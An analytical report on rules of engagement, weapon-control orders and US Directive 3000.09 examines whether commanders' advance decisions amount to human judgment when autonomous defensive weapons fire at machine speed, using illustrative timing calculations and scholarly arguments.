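# Rules of Engagement and Standing Orders as Human Judgment Exercised Before Machine-Speed Combat

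## Rules of engagement, weapon-control orders and machine speed

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent military authority that state when, where, against whom and how armed forces may use force. A government cannot instruct every ship and battery at the moment each one meets an unknown aircraft, so it decides beforehand what they may do. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook for military lawyers, says that one purpose of ROE is to make national policy guide the actions of commanders who may have no contact with higher authority.

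Some weapons now have to act faster than a person can decide. Their defenders argue that human judgment still governs them because people wrote the rules of engagement (ROE), set the air-defence orders and approved the weapons for use. Testing that argument requires defining some terms and estimating roughly how many seconds are available for a decision.

### Law, rules and tactics

The law of war (also called the law of armed conflict) is the body of treaty and custom that binds states when they fight. Among other things, it forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered. ROE may be stricter than this law but never looser, and the reasons for the extra strictness are often political. According to the Army chapter, a government may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion or to keep a conflict from escalating. It may also allow a unit training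 abroad to use force only in self-defence, which emphasizes that the unit is not there to fight.

Obeying the ROE does not make an attack lawful. A gunner who fires on a surrendering crew breaks the law even if the orders permitted it. If the gunner instead destroys a lawful target that the ROE had placed off limits, that is disobeying an order but not a war crime.

ROE determine whether force is permitted, while tactics concern how to use it well. Tactical decisions include how to position a ship, which missile to use and at what range to fire. The two overlap slightly, since ROE can also grant or withhold the authority to use a particular weapon or tactic.

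States write their own ROE and do not all define self-defence the same way, which complicates matters for coalitions. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law publishes a handbook to help any nation or group of nations with ROE drafting and training. The examples here are mostly American because the United States has published more of its rules than most states.

### The standing US rules

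The permanent American rules are the Standing Rules of Engagement (SROE), which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, issued on 13 June 2005 as instruction CJCSI 3121.01B. They stay in effect until rescinded, and the 2005 edition was still current when the Army chapter appeared fifteen years later. Much of the text is secret, but the redacted copy that the Department of Defense (2023) released in response to a freedom-of-information request shows the basic structure.

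That structure has two tracks, self-defence and mission accomplishment. A unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and no mission order can remove either. Commanders may, however, limit self-defence by individual members of the unit. Mission accomplishment covers the force a unit uses to carry out its assigned task. Superiors can widen or narrow permission to use this force, within the law.

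A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that it has designated for protection. Force that directly impedes the mission of US forces also counts. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force of either kind. A sensor may be able to register a hostile act, but hostile intent has to be inferred from behaviour and context. Under the SROE, commanders use their best judgment to make that inference, drawing on intelligence, political and military circumstances, and what they know of the other side's technology. The instruction adds that "imminent" need not mean immediate, and that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". It then gives examples, but the Department of Defense withheld most of them, and a line about missile-capable aircraft is cut off partway. A machine meant to recognise hostile intent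 has to be given some such list, and by the instruction's own terms the list will have gaps.

Three principles limit the response:

- Forces should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw, when time and circumstances permit.
- Necessity lasts only as long as the hostile act or intent does.
- The force may exceed the attack in means and intensity, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what a decisive response requires.

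Once the appropriate US authority declares a force hostile, American units may engage its members on sight, even if they have done nothing threatening. The Army chapter describes this as a shift from conduct to status as the basis for engagement. The law of war still protects members who surrender or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness.

Supplemental measures adjust the rules for using force to accomplish a mission. Some permit an operation, tactic or weapon that is not otherwise allowed, and only the President, the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander (the officer in charge of a whole region or function) can approve them. The rest only restrict the use of force, and subordinate commanders can adopt them on their own.

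Where no measure applies, commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic available to them unless a superior has reserved or restricted it. So, on a plain reading of the SROE, a commander abroad can use an autonomous weapon that has passed its reviews even if the ROE do not mention it. By contrast, the companion rules for most military work inside the United States require the Secretary's consent for any weapon or tactic they do not approve.

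### Free, tight and hold

An air-defence crew needs something shorter than all this. In U.S. Air Force doctrine, the officer responsible for air defence over an area has three tools for managing the battle, and can delegate authority over them down to the tactical level. Air defence warning conditions tell units how likely an attack is. Fire control orders start or stop particular engagements. Weapon-control status, which matters most here, fixes how sure a crew must be of a target's identity before firing. It has three settings:

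- Weapons free: the crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: the crew may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold: the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

Suppose an aircraft is 60 km from a missile battery and flying towards it at 230 metres per second. It does not answer the coded radio interrogation by which friendly military aircraft identify themselves, it matches no flight plan the battery holds, and it has done nothing threatening. Under weapons free, the crew may fire, because nothing shows that the aircraft is friendly. Under weapons tight, the crew may not fire, because failing to answer does not prove that the aircraft is hostile. If the battery then detects radar emissions that only an enemy bomber produces, the crew may fire under weapons tight but must still wait for an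 order under weapons hold. If the bomber releases a missile at the battery, the crew may defend itself under all three orders.

Weapons free permits the crew to fire, but they still have to consider what they are shooting at. The SROE list factors to weigh before using force in self-defence against something in the air. The object may be a civilian aircraft, an aircraft in distress, one whose crew is lost, or one with no crew. The pilot may be a defector who needs safe passage, or hijackers may be in control. Several of these possibilities fit the silent aircraft above well. It is flying at 230 metres per second, so the battery has a little over four minutes to consider them before the aircraft is overhead.

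The officer who sets the status is, in effect, choosing which mistake to risk. Weapons free raises the risk that the battery shoots down a friendly aircraft or an airliner, while weapons hold raises the risk that it fires too late. The officer makes that choice for every aircraft that appears while the order stands, before seeing any of them. This report calls such a decision an advance judgment, meaning a human decision about force made before the particular target or situation is known.

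### Who or what picks the target

Weapon-control status fixes the standard of identification. It does not settle whether a person or a machine applies that standard, which is where degrees of autonomy come in. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the categories in the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to an aircraft chosen by the crew belongs here.
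- An operator-supervised system selects and engages targets by itself, while an operator watches and can stop it.
- A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further action by an operator.

These categories depend on the operator's role in choosing targets and have little to do with how sophisticated the weapon is. A very advanced cruise missile that flies to a building a planner has chosen is semi-autonomous. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that has defended warships for decades, is much simpler, but in its automatic mode it can search, track and fire without a further command. Switching modes can change a weapon's category, so it often makes more sense to classify a weapon by its current mode than by its type.

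When the silent aircraft appears under weapons tight, a person in a semi-autonomous battery decides whether the evidence amounts to positive identification and then selects the target. In an operator-supervised battery, software compares the track with stored criteria and begins the engagement, and the operator has until launch, or sometimes slightly longer, to stop it. In a fully autonomous battery, the software's comparison alone determines whether to engage. The same order applies in all three, but the level of autonomy affects whether anyone can notice that the stored criteria do not suit this aircraft.

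These terms have no agreed international definition, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal addresses a real weakness in the definitions, because if software draws up a list of targets and an officer approves each one in a few seconds, it is unclear whether a human operator has "selected" them. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and press coverage does not appear to report a new text, so the definitions above are those of 2023.

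NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revised doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the directive's terms, that is roughly a move from semi-autonomous to operator-supervised systems. The doctrine also states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the doctrine unless the official meant only current practice.

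### How little time there is

The speed argument is easiest to judge with numbers. Radar sees in nearly straight lines, so a missile that skims the waves stays hidden until it rises over the horizon. The distance at which it appears is roughly

$$d \approx 4.1\,(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2})$$

kilometres, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 16 metres above the water first sees a missile flying at 4 metres from about 25 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 83 seconds. At 850 metres per second it takes 29.

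The steps needed to intercept the missile take up most of that time. The defending ship has to confirm that the radar return is a real object, work out its course, identify it and launch an interceptor. The interceptor then has to reach the missile far enough away for the debris to fall short of the ship. The allowances below are illustrative round figures and do not describe any particular system. They assume that the interception must happen at least 3 km from the ship and that the interceptor averages 600 metres per second.

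| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first sight to impact | 83.3 | 29.4 |
| Missile's last 3 km, too close to intercept | −10.0 | −3.5 |
| Interceptor's flight to 3 km | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Launch sequence | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Detection and tracking | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Identification | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Left for a decision | 50.3 | 2.9 |

Fifty seconds is tight, but it is enough for an operator to tell the captain, for the captain to ask a question, and even for someone to try a radio warning. In 2.9 seconds, an operator already looking at the right part of the screen might press a button. If identification takes 13 seconds instead of 10, there is no time even for that.

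A careful defender would also like to fire once, check whether the shot worked, and fire again if it did not. If the check takes 4 seconds and the second launch and flight take the same 3 and 5 seconds as before, the first interception must happen 12 seconds before the missile gets within 3 km. That still leaves about 32 seconds for the first decision against the slower missile, but against the faster one, the first interceptor would have to leave the ship 8 seconds before the missile came over the horizon.

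"Machine speed" describes the relation between the time left for a decision and the time a person needs to reach it and pass it on. It therefore varies with the situation, even for the same weapon. Four of the slower missiles arriving together leave a single decision-maker about 12 seconds for each, but an airborne radar can see over the horizon and restore much of the lost time. The silent aircraft in the earlier example left four minutes, so it did not pose a machine-speed problem. The SROE call for a warning when time and circumstances permit, so the warning is the first part of self-defence to be dropped when a decision must be made at machine speed.

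### One engagement, from approval to interception

This hypothetical engagement uses the figures above. A warship is passing through a strait under weapons tight when a missile comes at it from the shore at 850 metres per second. Times count back from the interceptor's launch.

- Eight months before: officials approve the ship's defensive system for use. Engineers and officers have settled which combinations of speed, height, heading and radio silence the software will class as an incoming missile. The SROE have been in force for years.
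- Six days before: the regional commander issues supplemental measures for the passage, one of which restricts fire over a neutral country's coast.
- Forty minutes before: the air-defence commander orders weapons tight.
- Twelve minutes before: a report arrives of missile launchers moving on the shore. The captain switches the system from a mode in which the operator selects each target to one in which the operator can watch and stop it.
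- 18 seconds before: the missile comes over the horizon.
- 13 seconds before: the system has a firm track, and a symbol appears on the operator's screen.
- 3 seconds before: the track matches the stored criteria, and the software starts the launch sequence. The operator can still stop it.
- Launch: the missile is a little under 10 km away.
- 7 seconds after: the interceptor meets it about 4 km from the ship, with some 5 seconds to spare.

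The launch needs no further human decision after the captain switches modes at twelve minutes. Nobody had seen this missile before then, so the humans had made decisions only about kinds of object, places and degrees of certainty. The operator can veto the launch, but the symbol is visible for thirteen seconds and the system has not classified it for the first ten. If the captain had left the system in its earlier mode, the operator would have had about three seconds to approve the shot.

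## The argument that judgment can be exercised in advance

Nobody approved the launch in the strait as it happened, but defenders of such weapons answer that people had decided to fire all the same. They did so in pieces and ahead of time, and the software only carried the decision out. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Decisions about force already come from many people at many different times, so the moment of firing has no special claim to be the moment of judgment.
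2. A rule can carry its author's judgment to cases that the author never sees.
3. The author can foresee the features of those cases that matter.
4. The machine applies the rule as its author meant it.
5. When the facts depart from the rule, someone can change the rule or stop the weapon in time.

If all five premises hold, a launch that nobody approves at the time is still an exercise of human judgment. Later sections use doctrine and combat incidents to test whether rule writers foresee enough, whether machines apply rules faithfully and whether changes arrive in time, which are largely questions of fact. This section tests the first two premises, because if people cannot exercise judgment through a rule at all, even perfect foresight and software would not help.

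### The wider loop

People often describe the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon as "in the loop" and the supervisor of an autonomous one as "on the loop". Delegates at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have also spoken of a "wider loop". Even when a weapon fires without anyone's approval, this wider loop includes the people who chose the kinds of target, planned the operation and limited where and for how long the weapon could search.

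The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the talks, explained that the Pentagon's directive, which uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", deliberately permits weapons that engineers have programmed to make targeting "decisions" (the paper's own quotation marks). On this view, people can assess whether a target is a military objective, and the machine needs only to recognise something simpler. In a later paper, the United States (2019) called internal testing and legal review essential to carrying out the law's requirements, and both happen before a weapon meets any target.

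Robert Work, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian from 2014 to 2017, set out a similar position in seven principles in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Under these principles, only people may start a sequence of actions that could kill, and switching on a weapon that finds its own targets counts as starting one. Responsibility never passes to the machine. Whoever authorises the weapon must know enough about its performance, the intended target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it alone. For Work, an engagement meets the standard of human judgment if it is "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack".

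His example is a dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition selects its own vehicle within seconds, so a rule that a person must approve every strike would require 40 operators. He points out that nobody has ever demanded that much supervision of unguided bombs.

Anja Dahlmann called the extreme case "boxed autonomy", according to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS*, a report on a side event at the April 2018 talks. People gather all the information and set all the safeguards beforehand, and the machine falls back on predefined responses if it detects a problem in itself. Dahlmann presented this as the scenario with the least human control.

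The first premise is hard to fault as a description of how armed forces work. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists three kinds of control: over the weapon's parameters, over the environment in which forces use it, and through interaction between human and machine. People can exercise the first two before an engagement begins. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) summarises Australia's system of control, which starts with law and design, then runs through testing, training, strategic guidance and the decision to deploy. The decision to employ a weapon under particular ROE comes only after these stages.

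The premise that humans took part at some earlier point is true of every weapon. People designed, bought and laid even the landmines that have killed farmers. A test of earlier human involvement alone therefore cannot distinguish a well-governed weapon from a reckless one. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists, made a related complaint in a statement posted one day after the date on the American working paper. It welcomed states' move away from "broad, brush-stroke terms", among which it listed "the wider loop" and "appropriate human judgement" (ICRAC 2018).

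Dividing decisions among several people can also mean that nobody understands the whole situation. In the strait, the engineers knew which tracks the software would class as a missile, but they had never heard of this passage. The captain knew about the passage but perhaps not how the software would treat a fast, low-flying helicopter. Nobody may have considered how this software would behave in this strait. Work's condition about knowledge would prevent this if commanders met it, because it requires the person who authorises the weapon to understand both the weapon and its surroundings.

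His requirement of a direct tie to a decision to attack fits defensive systems less well. A captain who switches a system to automatic has not decided to attack anything, because no target has appeared yet. The captain has permitted a class of engagements, and the question is whether that can count as judging each engagement in the class.

Decisions about classes can at least be real judgments. Work describes a small loitering missile called LOCAAS, which American engineers developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It tested successfully, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong things, especially as the search grew wider or longer. They weighed that risk and rejected the weapon without having any particular target in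 view.

### What a rule settles beforehand

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, because the legislature sets the limit before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because the driver has to work out what is reasonable on a particular road in particular weather, and a court may work it out again afterwards.

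The SROE's test of hostile intent is a standard in this sense, and somebody has to convert it into a rule before software can apply it. The rule might be to treat a track as hostile if it flies below 30 metres and faster than 250 metres per second, heads within five degrees of the ship and does not answer the friendly-aircraft interrogation.

Applying a standard involves deciding what counts as meeting it and then finding out whether the facts fit. The rule's author makes that decision beforehand and leaves only the fact-finding for the event. Judgment exercised in advance can therefore settle only what counts, because the facts of the case do not exist yet.

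A single number can contain a good deal of this judgment. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes an example of a targeting rule: fire if the camera image matches one in the database with a probability of more than 95 per cent, and otherwise keep searching. Let $M$ be the harm that follows if the weapon holds fire against a real attacker, and $W$ the harm that follows if it fires at something else. If the object is an attacker with probability $p$, holding fire costs $pM$ on average and firing costs $(1-p)W$. Firing then does less harm when

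$$p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

A threshold of 95 per cent suits somebody who thinks a wrongful shot is 19 times as bad as a missed attacker, while somebody who thinks the two equally bad would set it at 50 per cent. This calculation leaves out the legal limits on firing at all, and it assumes that the software's percentages are accurate, which they may not be. But it shows that the second premise is partly right, because whoever wrote "95" weighed one harm against the other, knowingly or not, and the weapon will apply that weighing in cases that person never sees.

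A single threshold, though, reflects only one ratio between the harm of firing wrongly and the harm of holding fire. A captain who thought a doubtful object might be an airliner would want a higher threshold than one who thought it might be a stray drone, but the rule gives both 95 per cent. Its author could add separate thresholds for objects on civilian flight paths and for aircraft in distress, but can do this only for cases somebody has foreseen.

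Rules capture human judgment best when cases are frequent and similar. Sea-skimming missiles flying at 850 metres per second closely resemble one another, and almost nothing else behaves like them. Small boats approaching a warship, however, may be fishing, smuggling, lost, curious or attacking, and what distinguishes them may be a detail that no rule-writer would have thought to list.

### A directive signed in advance

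Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, has worked out how a commander might make such decisions in practice. She asks whether a person can validly direct later actions that may kill and still be responsible for them. Medicine has a precedent in the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to say which treatments, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, they would refuse if they became unable to decide. The patient must have the mental capacity to choose and must not act on misleading or insufficient information. A directive carries more legal weight if it follows sustained discussion with doctors rather than a single conversation.

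Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems. A commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience. In simulation, they could slow down a fast engagement or speed up a long patrol so that a person could think about each decision at an ordinary pace. The commander would then sign the directive, which would describe the system, the conditions in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out and the legal obligations that apply. It would also record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. In the field, the system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive.

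Her less controversial examples include robots that search a collapsed mine for survivors and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. She argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in some case, it ought to have a directive that sets out why, but she does not endorse any particular weapon.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent has worked poorly. Directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but a good deal of evidence suggests that they make little difference to the outcomes that matter. Clinical conditions change quickly, and people's decisions change with them. It is also very hard to discuss in enough depth the combinations of illness and treatment that may arise. Devitt tells militaries to take this evidence seriously. She hopes that machines will be easier, because commanders can confine them to functions that people can plan for, and because a machine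 will stick to the agreement. The second reason is weak, because medical directives mostly fail when the patient's situation differs from what the patient imagined, and a machine's consistency would not solve that problem.

The comparison also fails on consent. A patient's directive has authority because the patient consents to what will happen to their own body, but a commander signs a directive about what will happen to other people, who have not consented. Devitt considers a version of this objection, that commanders put nothing of their own at stake, and replies that they risk blame and moral injury (lasting psychological harm from having taken part in a wrong). Those risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but they don't replace the consent of the people under fire. The commander's directive must get its authority from the law of war and the chain of command, as any other order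 does.

A relative or doctor interprets a care directive at the bedside and can ask what the patient would have wanted in circumstances the document does not mention. Experience with care directives therefore shows how advance judgment performs when a second human judgment follows it, whereas an advance control directive for machine-speed combat would have to work without that second judgment.

The analogy to care directives holds best for prohibitions. Patients mostly use these directives to refuse treatment, and a refusal is easier to write and to follow than an authorisation. Writing "Do not fire over the neutral coast" requires much less foresight than writing "fire at anything that behaves like this".

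### Kinds of target and particular people

Some critics would reject even a well-written directive. Christof Heyns, formerly the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, held that a human being should "decide afresh" each time whether to use lethal force. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which vehicle it will strike, where, or when, and so arguably does not intend that particular attack.

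*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) illustrates the worry with a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. A young Afghan girl herding goats circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her, although an autonomous weapon might lawfully have done so. A better rule could exempt children, but Heyns's objection would still apply, because the weapon would spare her without anyone having considered her.

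Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks the objection misdescribes the machine. He argues that autonomous weapons execute targeting rules and do not decide anything. When one of them kills, the people who determined what kinds of target it attacks have decided to kill. He adds that armed forces have long attacked targets by category without much moral protest. A helicopter crew that drops a Mark 46 torpedo on a sonar contact sends it after any submarine within range. Soldiers who lay down barrage fire shell an area and presume that whatever they hit there is a lawful target.

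These precedents show that targeting by general description is old, but not that deciding about a kind of target amounts to deciding about each member of it. Some of them worked because the difference hardly mattered. Heller also cites the CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that waited in deep water and released a torpedo at Soviet submarines. According to Work, it ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Almost anything that fitted the description was therefore an enemy submarine, and judging each target individually would have changed little.

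An incoming missile is an even easier case, since it has no crew to spare and no reasons to consider. Heyns's objection has little force against the interceptor in the strait, provided that the object really is a missile, but it is strong against a rule that lets a weapon fire at aircraft or people. Scharre's team had time to look at the girl, but with three seconds, the choice is between a rule and a hurried glance. The fresh decision that Heyns wanted may not be possible unless the commander keeps the weapon out of that situation altogether.

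### Who answers for the rule

According to Devitt's 2023 chapter, a person is morally responsible only if they decided freely, knew the circumstances, were capable of acting on the decision and could foresee the consequences reasonably well.

Suppose the object over the strait had been a helicopter. The engineers who wrote the classification criteria were free and capable, but they did not know the circumstances. The operator was there and saw the symbol, but had three seconds to doubt the software. Devitt calls people in that position "cooked apples", sane and competent soldiers who absorb the blame for a system in which they have lost any real say. The engineers and the operator can each have a good excuse for the same deaths. Work's principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine does not identify which human is responsible.

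Devitt proposes having one commander sign. She considers letting a team share the responsibility, and looks at planned Australian legislation that would make the company behind a self-driving car's software liable while the software drives. She argues that war is different because acts of force are political, and their legitimacy depends on tying them to specific people. She suggests that more senior commanders understand every directive beneath them and accept ultimate responsibility for it.

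A signature usefully establishes who is accountable, but it does not mean that the signer judged a case they had no means of foreseeing. Under Devitt's own conditions, a commander would be excused if staff had supplied partial information to suit an agenda. A state could still hold the commander liable, as many legal systems do with the owners of dangerous animals, but that liability would not be evidence that anyone had judged the case.

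### Tools that change their users

In the argument so far, a weapon is a tool that carries out a person's intentions without changing the person. Schwarz, who teaches at Queen Mary University of London and delivered ICRAC's 2018 statement, rejects that picture in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. She argues that people who work inside a complex technical system come to see and reason in its terms. To act as moral agents, they would need to understand themselves as moral agents, know enough about what is happening, and make the decision using their own judgment. She thinks AI-enabled weapons erode all three conditions.

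Schwarz describes the damage in terms of three limits. The cognitive limit is automation bias, the well-documented tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. The epistemic limit is that operators often cannot tell what a machine-learning system's recommendation is based on, and frequent software updates keep them from building up a reliable sense of how the system behaves. The temporal limit is that the system presents each choice as urgent, while moral reasoning is slow. Schwarz warns that people who rarely make these decisions properly may, over time, lose the ability to make them.

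Her main concern is the human who remains somewhere in the targeting process, so a defender of advance judgment could accept much of this and reply that it is a reason to decide earlier. The reply works for speed, since someone writing a directive has months. It works less well for opacity, because a writer who cannot tell what the system responds to does not really know what rule has gone into the weapon. It may fail for the loss of skill, since Devitt lists operational experience among the things a writer of directives needs. If machines handle most fast engagements for twenty years, few of the officers writing the rules will have made such decisions themselves.

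### Decisions made in cooler moments

Heller quotes Schwarz's passage on automation bias as evidence for the opposite conclusion. He sees little point in insisting on human supervision if people supervise machines badly. He thinks critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, stays calm and reasons well, while real soldiers are tired and frightened and make most decisions by rules of thumb.

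One experiment he cites resembles the situation of the ship in the strait. In 1993 Bruce Perrin and colleagues asked trained naval air-defence officers to judge the threat from approaching aircraft in six simulated scenarios of 18 minutes each. The officers could use radar emissions, flight schedules, radio replies, altitude and speed. They ignored how common each kind of aircraft was and did not allow for unreliable sources. The order of the evidence swayed them, and they remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusion. Experienced officers did no better than trainees.

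The people who program and activate weapons are also human, but they decide in what Heller calls the "cooler moments" before combat, when they have time to consult, argue and check. He therefore prefers what the engineer Mary Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people confirm beforehand that a kind of target is lawful and that the weapon can handle the mission at least as well as soldiers would.

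This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a decision is better because a human makes it on the spot, but it establishes less about the quality of decisions made early. Heller himself reports research in which urging people to take more care did not appreciably reduce many of the same biases, so it is unclear how much working in a quiet office would reduce them. He also describes a bias towards whatever is easy to imagine, which takes hold when people have no similar cases to draw on. Someone writing rules for a war that has not started is in much the same position. The rule-writer has more time than the operator but knows less about the case, and which of them judges better will depend on how much the missing facts matter.

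When ships share a rule, their errors also tend to occur together. Suppose 100 crews each meet one ambiguous aircraft, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of misjudging it. About ten will get it wrong. If all 100 ships instead follow the same rule, and each meets a kind of aircraft that the rule misclassifies, all 100 will get it wrong. The rule may still make fewer mistakes over a whole war, because most aircraft will be of kinds it handles correctly. But it will repeat the same mistake on every ship until somebody notices the pattern and changes the rule.

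## "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in US Directive 3000.09

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 governs the examination of autonomous weapons before they reach the fleet. Who examines them matters because one mistake can recur on every ship. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version in November 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive is internal policy rather than a statute, so it binds only the department's own people, and their leaders can rewrite it.

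The central requirement of Directive 3000.09 concerns the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

### A rule about design

The directive requires designers to make it possible for commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a weapon can meet that requirement even if no one exercises judgment on a given day. Because the requirement names commanders as well as operators, a decision by someone far from the weapon, some time before it fires, may count. The requirement does not mention individual targets or shots, and the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. The directive also explains how to get an autonomous weapon approved, which would make little sense if a person had to approve every shot.

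The ship's defensive system in the strait would probably meet the directive's requirement because the captain could choose the mode, and the operator could see the symbol and stop the launch. The operator had three seconds to act and did not, but that would not affect whether the system complied.

The directive's definition of an operator-supervised system requires that operators be able to step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but not that they be able to prevent the first shot. If a system fires once at the wrong object and the operator stops it before it fires again, whether the design met the definition depends on how much damage the first shot did.

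A separate paragraph of the directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the applicable ROE. The ROE therefore still bind a commander who uses an autonomous weapon. The captain in the strait would have broken the supplemental measure, and therefore the directive, by leaving the system free to fire over the neutral coast, however well the weapon was designed.

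### Testing, limits and failure

The central sentence gets most of its meaning from the duties listed beneath it. Engineers must verify that the hardware and software meet their specification and validate that the specification suits the job. Testers must then try the system in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures, and must look for unplanned behaviour. Together these steps must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, though the directive does not define that confidence numerically.

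The weapon must also complete each engagement within a time frame, area and other relevant constraints consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. This is the closest the directive comes to a procedure for unforeseen situations, and it is generally sensible, because stopping or getting operator input is safer than continuing without guidance.

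Requesting operator input helps less at machine speed. Against the faster missile, the ship had 2.9 seconds to decide, which is too little time to send a request and receive a reply. A weapon that reached one of its limits in that time could only stop, and the missile would get through.

A bigger difficulty is that the duty depends on limits somebody has already set. Suppose again that the object is a helicopter, flying low and fast across the strait, inside the permitted area and during the permitted hours. It breaches no limit, so the duty does not require the weapon to stop or ask an operator. The problem is what the object is, which limits on time and area do not address.

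The glossary does cover this case. Its definition of failure includes human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". It defines an unintended engagement as one against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. By these definitions, shooting down the helicopter would count as a failure even if every component worked and the software applied its stored criteria correctly.

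The directive does not require designers to eliminate such failures, but they must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. According to the glossary, this does not mean minimising the risk by never firing. The 95 per cent threshold in the previous section involves the same trade-off between the harm of a wrongful shot and the harm of a missed attacker. The directive lets the people who approve each weapon decide how to balance these harms.

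### Senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first three reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers, AI specialists and Joint Staff officers supports the reviewers.

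At the earlier review, the officials mostly examine plans. They check that the design would allow human judgment when forces use the weapon as expected, keeps engagements within the intended limits, and accounts for risks to non-targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

By the later review, the weapon's makers and the service that will use it must have demonstrated that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment and obey the ROE that are "applicable or reasonably expected to be applicable". Officials in Washington must therefore predict the rules for operations that may not have been planned yet. This is a reasonable requirement for a ship's missile defence, whose rules change little between deployments, but it is much harder to meet for a weapon that might be used in several very different wars.

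The later review also addresses the risk that a fleet will keep repeating one error. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. Somebody must also be monitoring the weapon's surroundings, data and use for changes that could lead to failures. Again, the directive gives no figure for "quickly enough". A two-week correction might do for a fault that shows up twice a year, but it would be too slow for one that shows up on every ship in the first hour of a war.

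An approved weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. A weapon approved for use against armoured vehicles in open desert would probably need a new review before anyone used it in a city.

Four kinds of weapon can skip senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship, a crewed vehicle or a staffed base against materiel targets (equipment, as opposed to people), when the attack is time-critical or large enough to overwhelm the defence.
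- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets.
- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel targets.

Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements and be approved through the ordinary process for buying weapons. An official must document why a weapon is exempt, and commanders need senior approval to use it outside that exemption.

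The system in the strait falls under the second exemption, so the three senior officials never have to consider the weapons for which machine speed is hardest to avoid. This is reasonable when the target is an unmanned missile, as it usually is, because an operator is watching and the alternative may be a sunken ship. But the exemption doesn't exclude crewed aircraft, so they presumably count as materiel too, and attacking one could kill the people inside.

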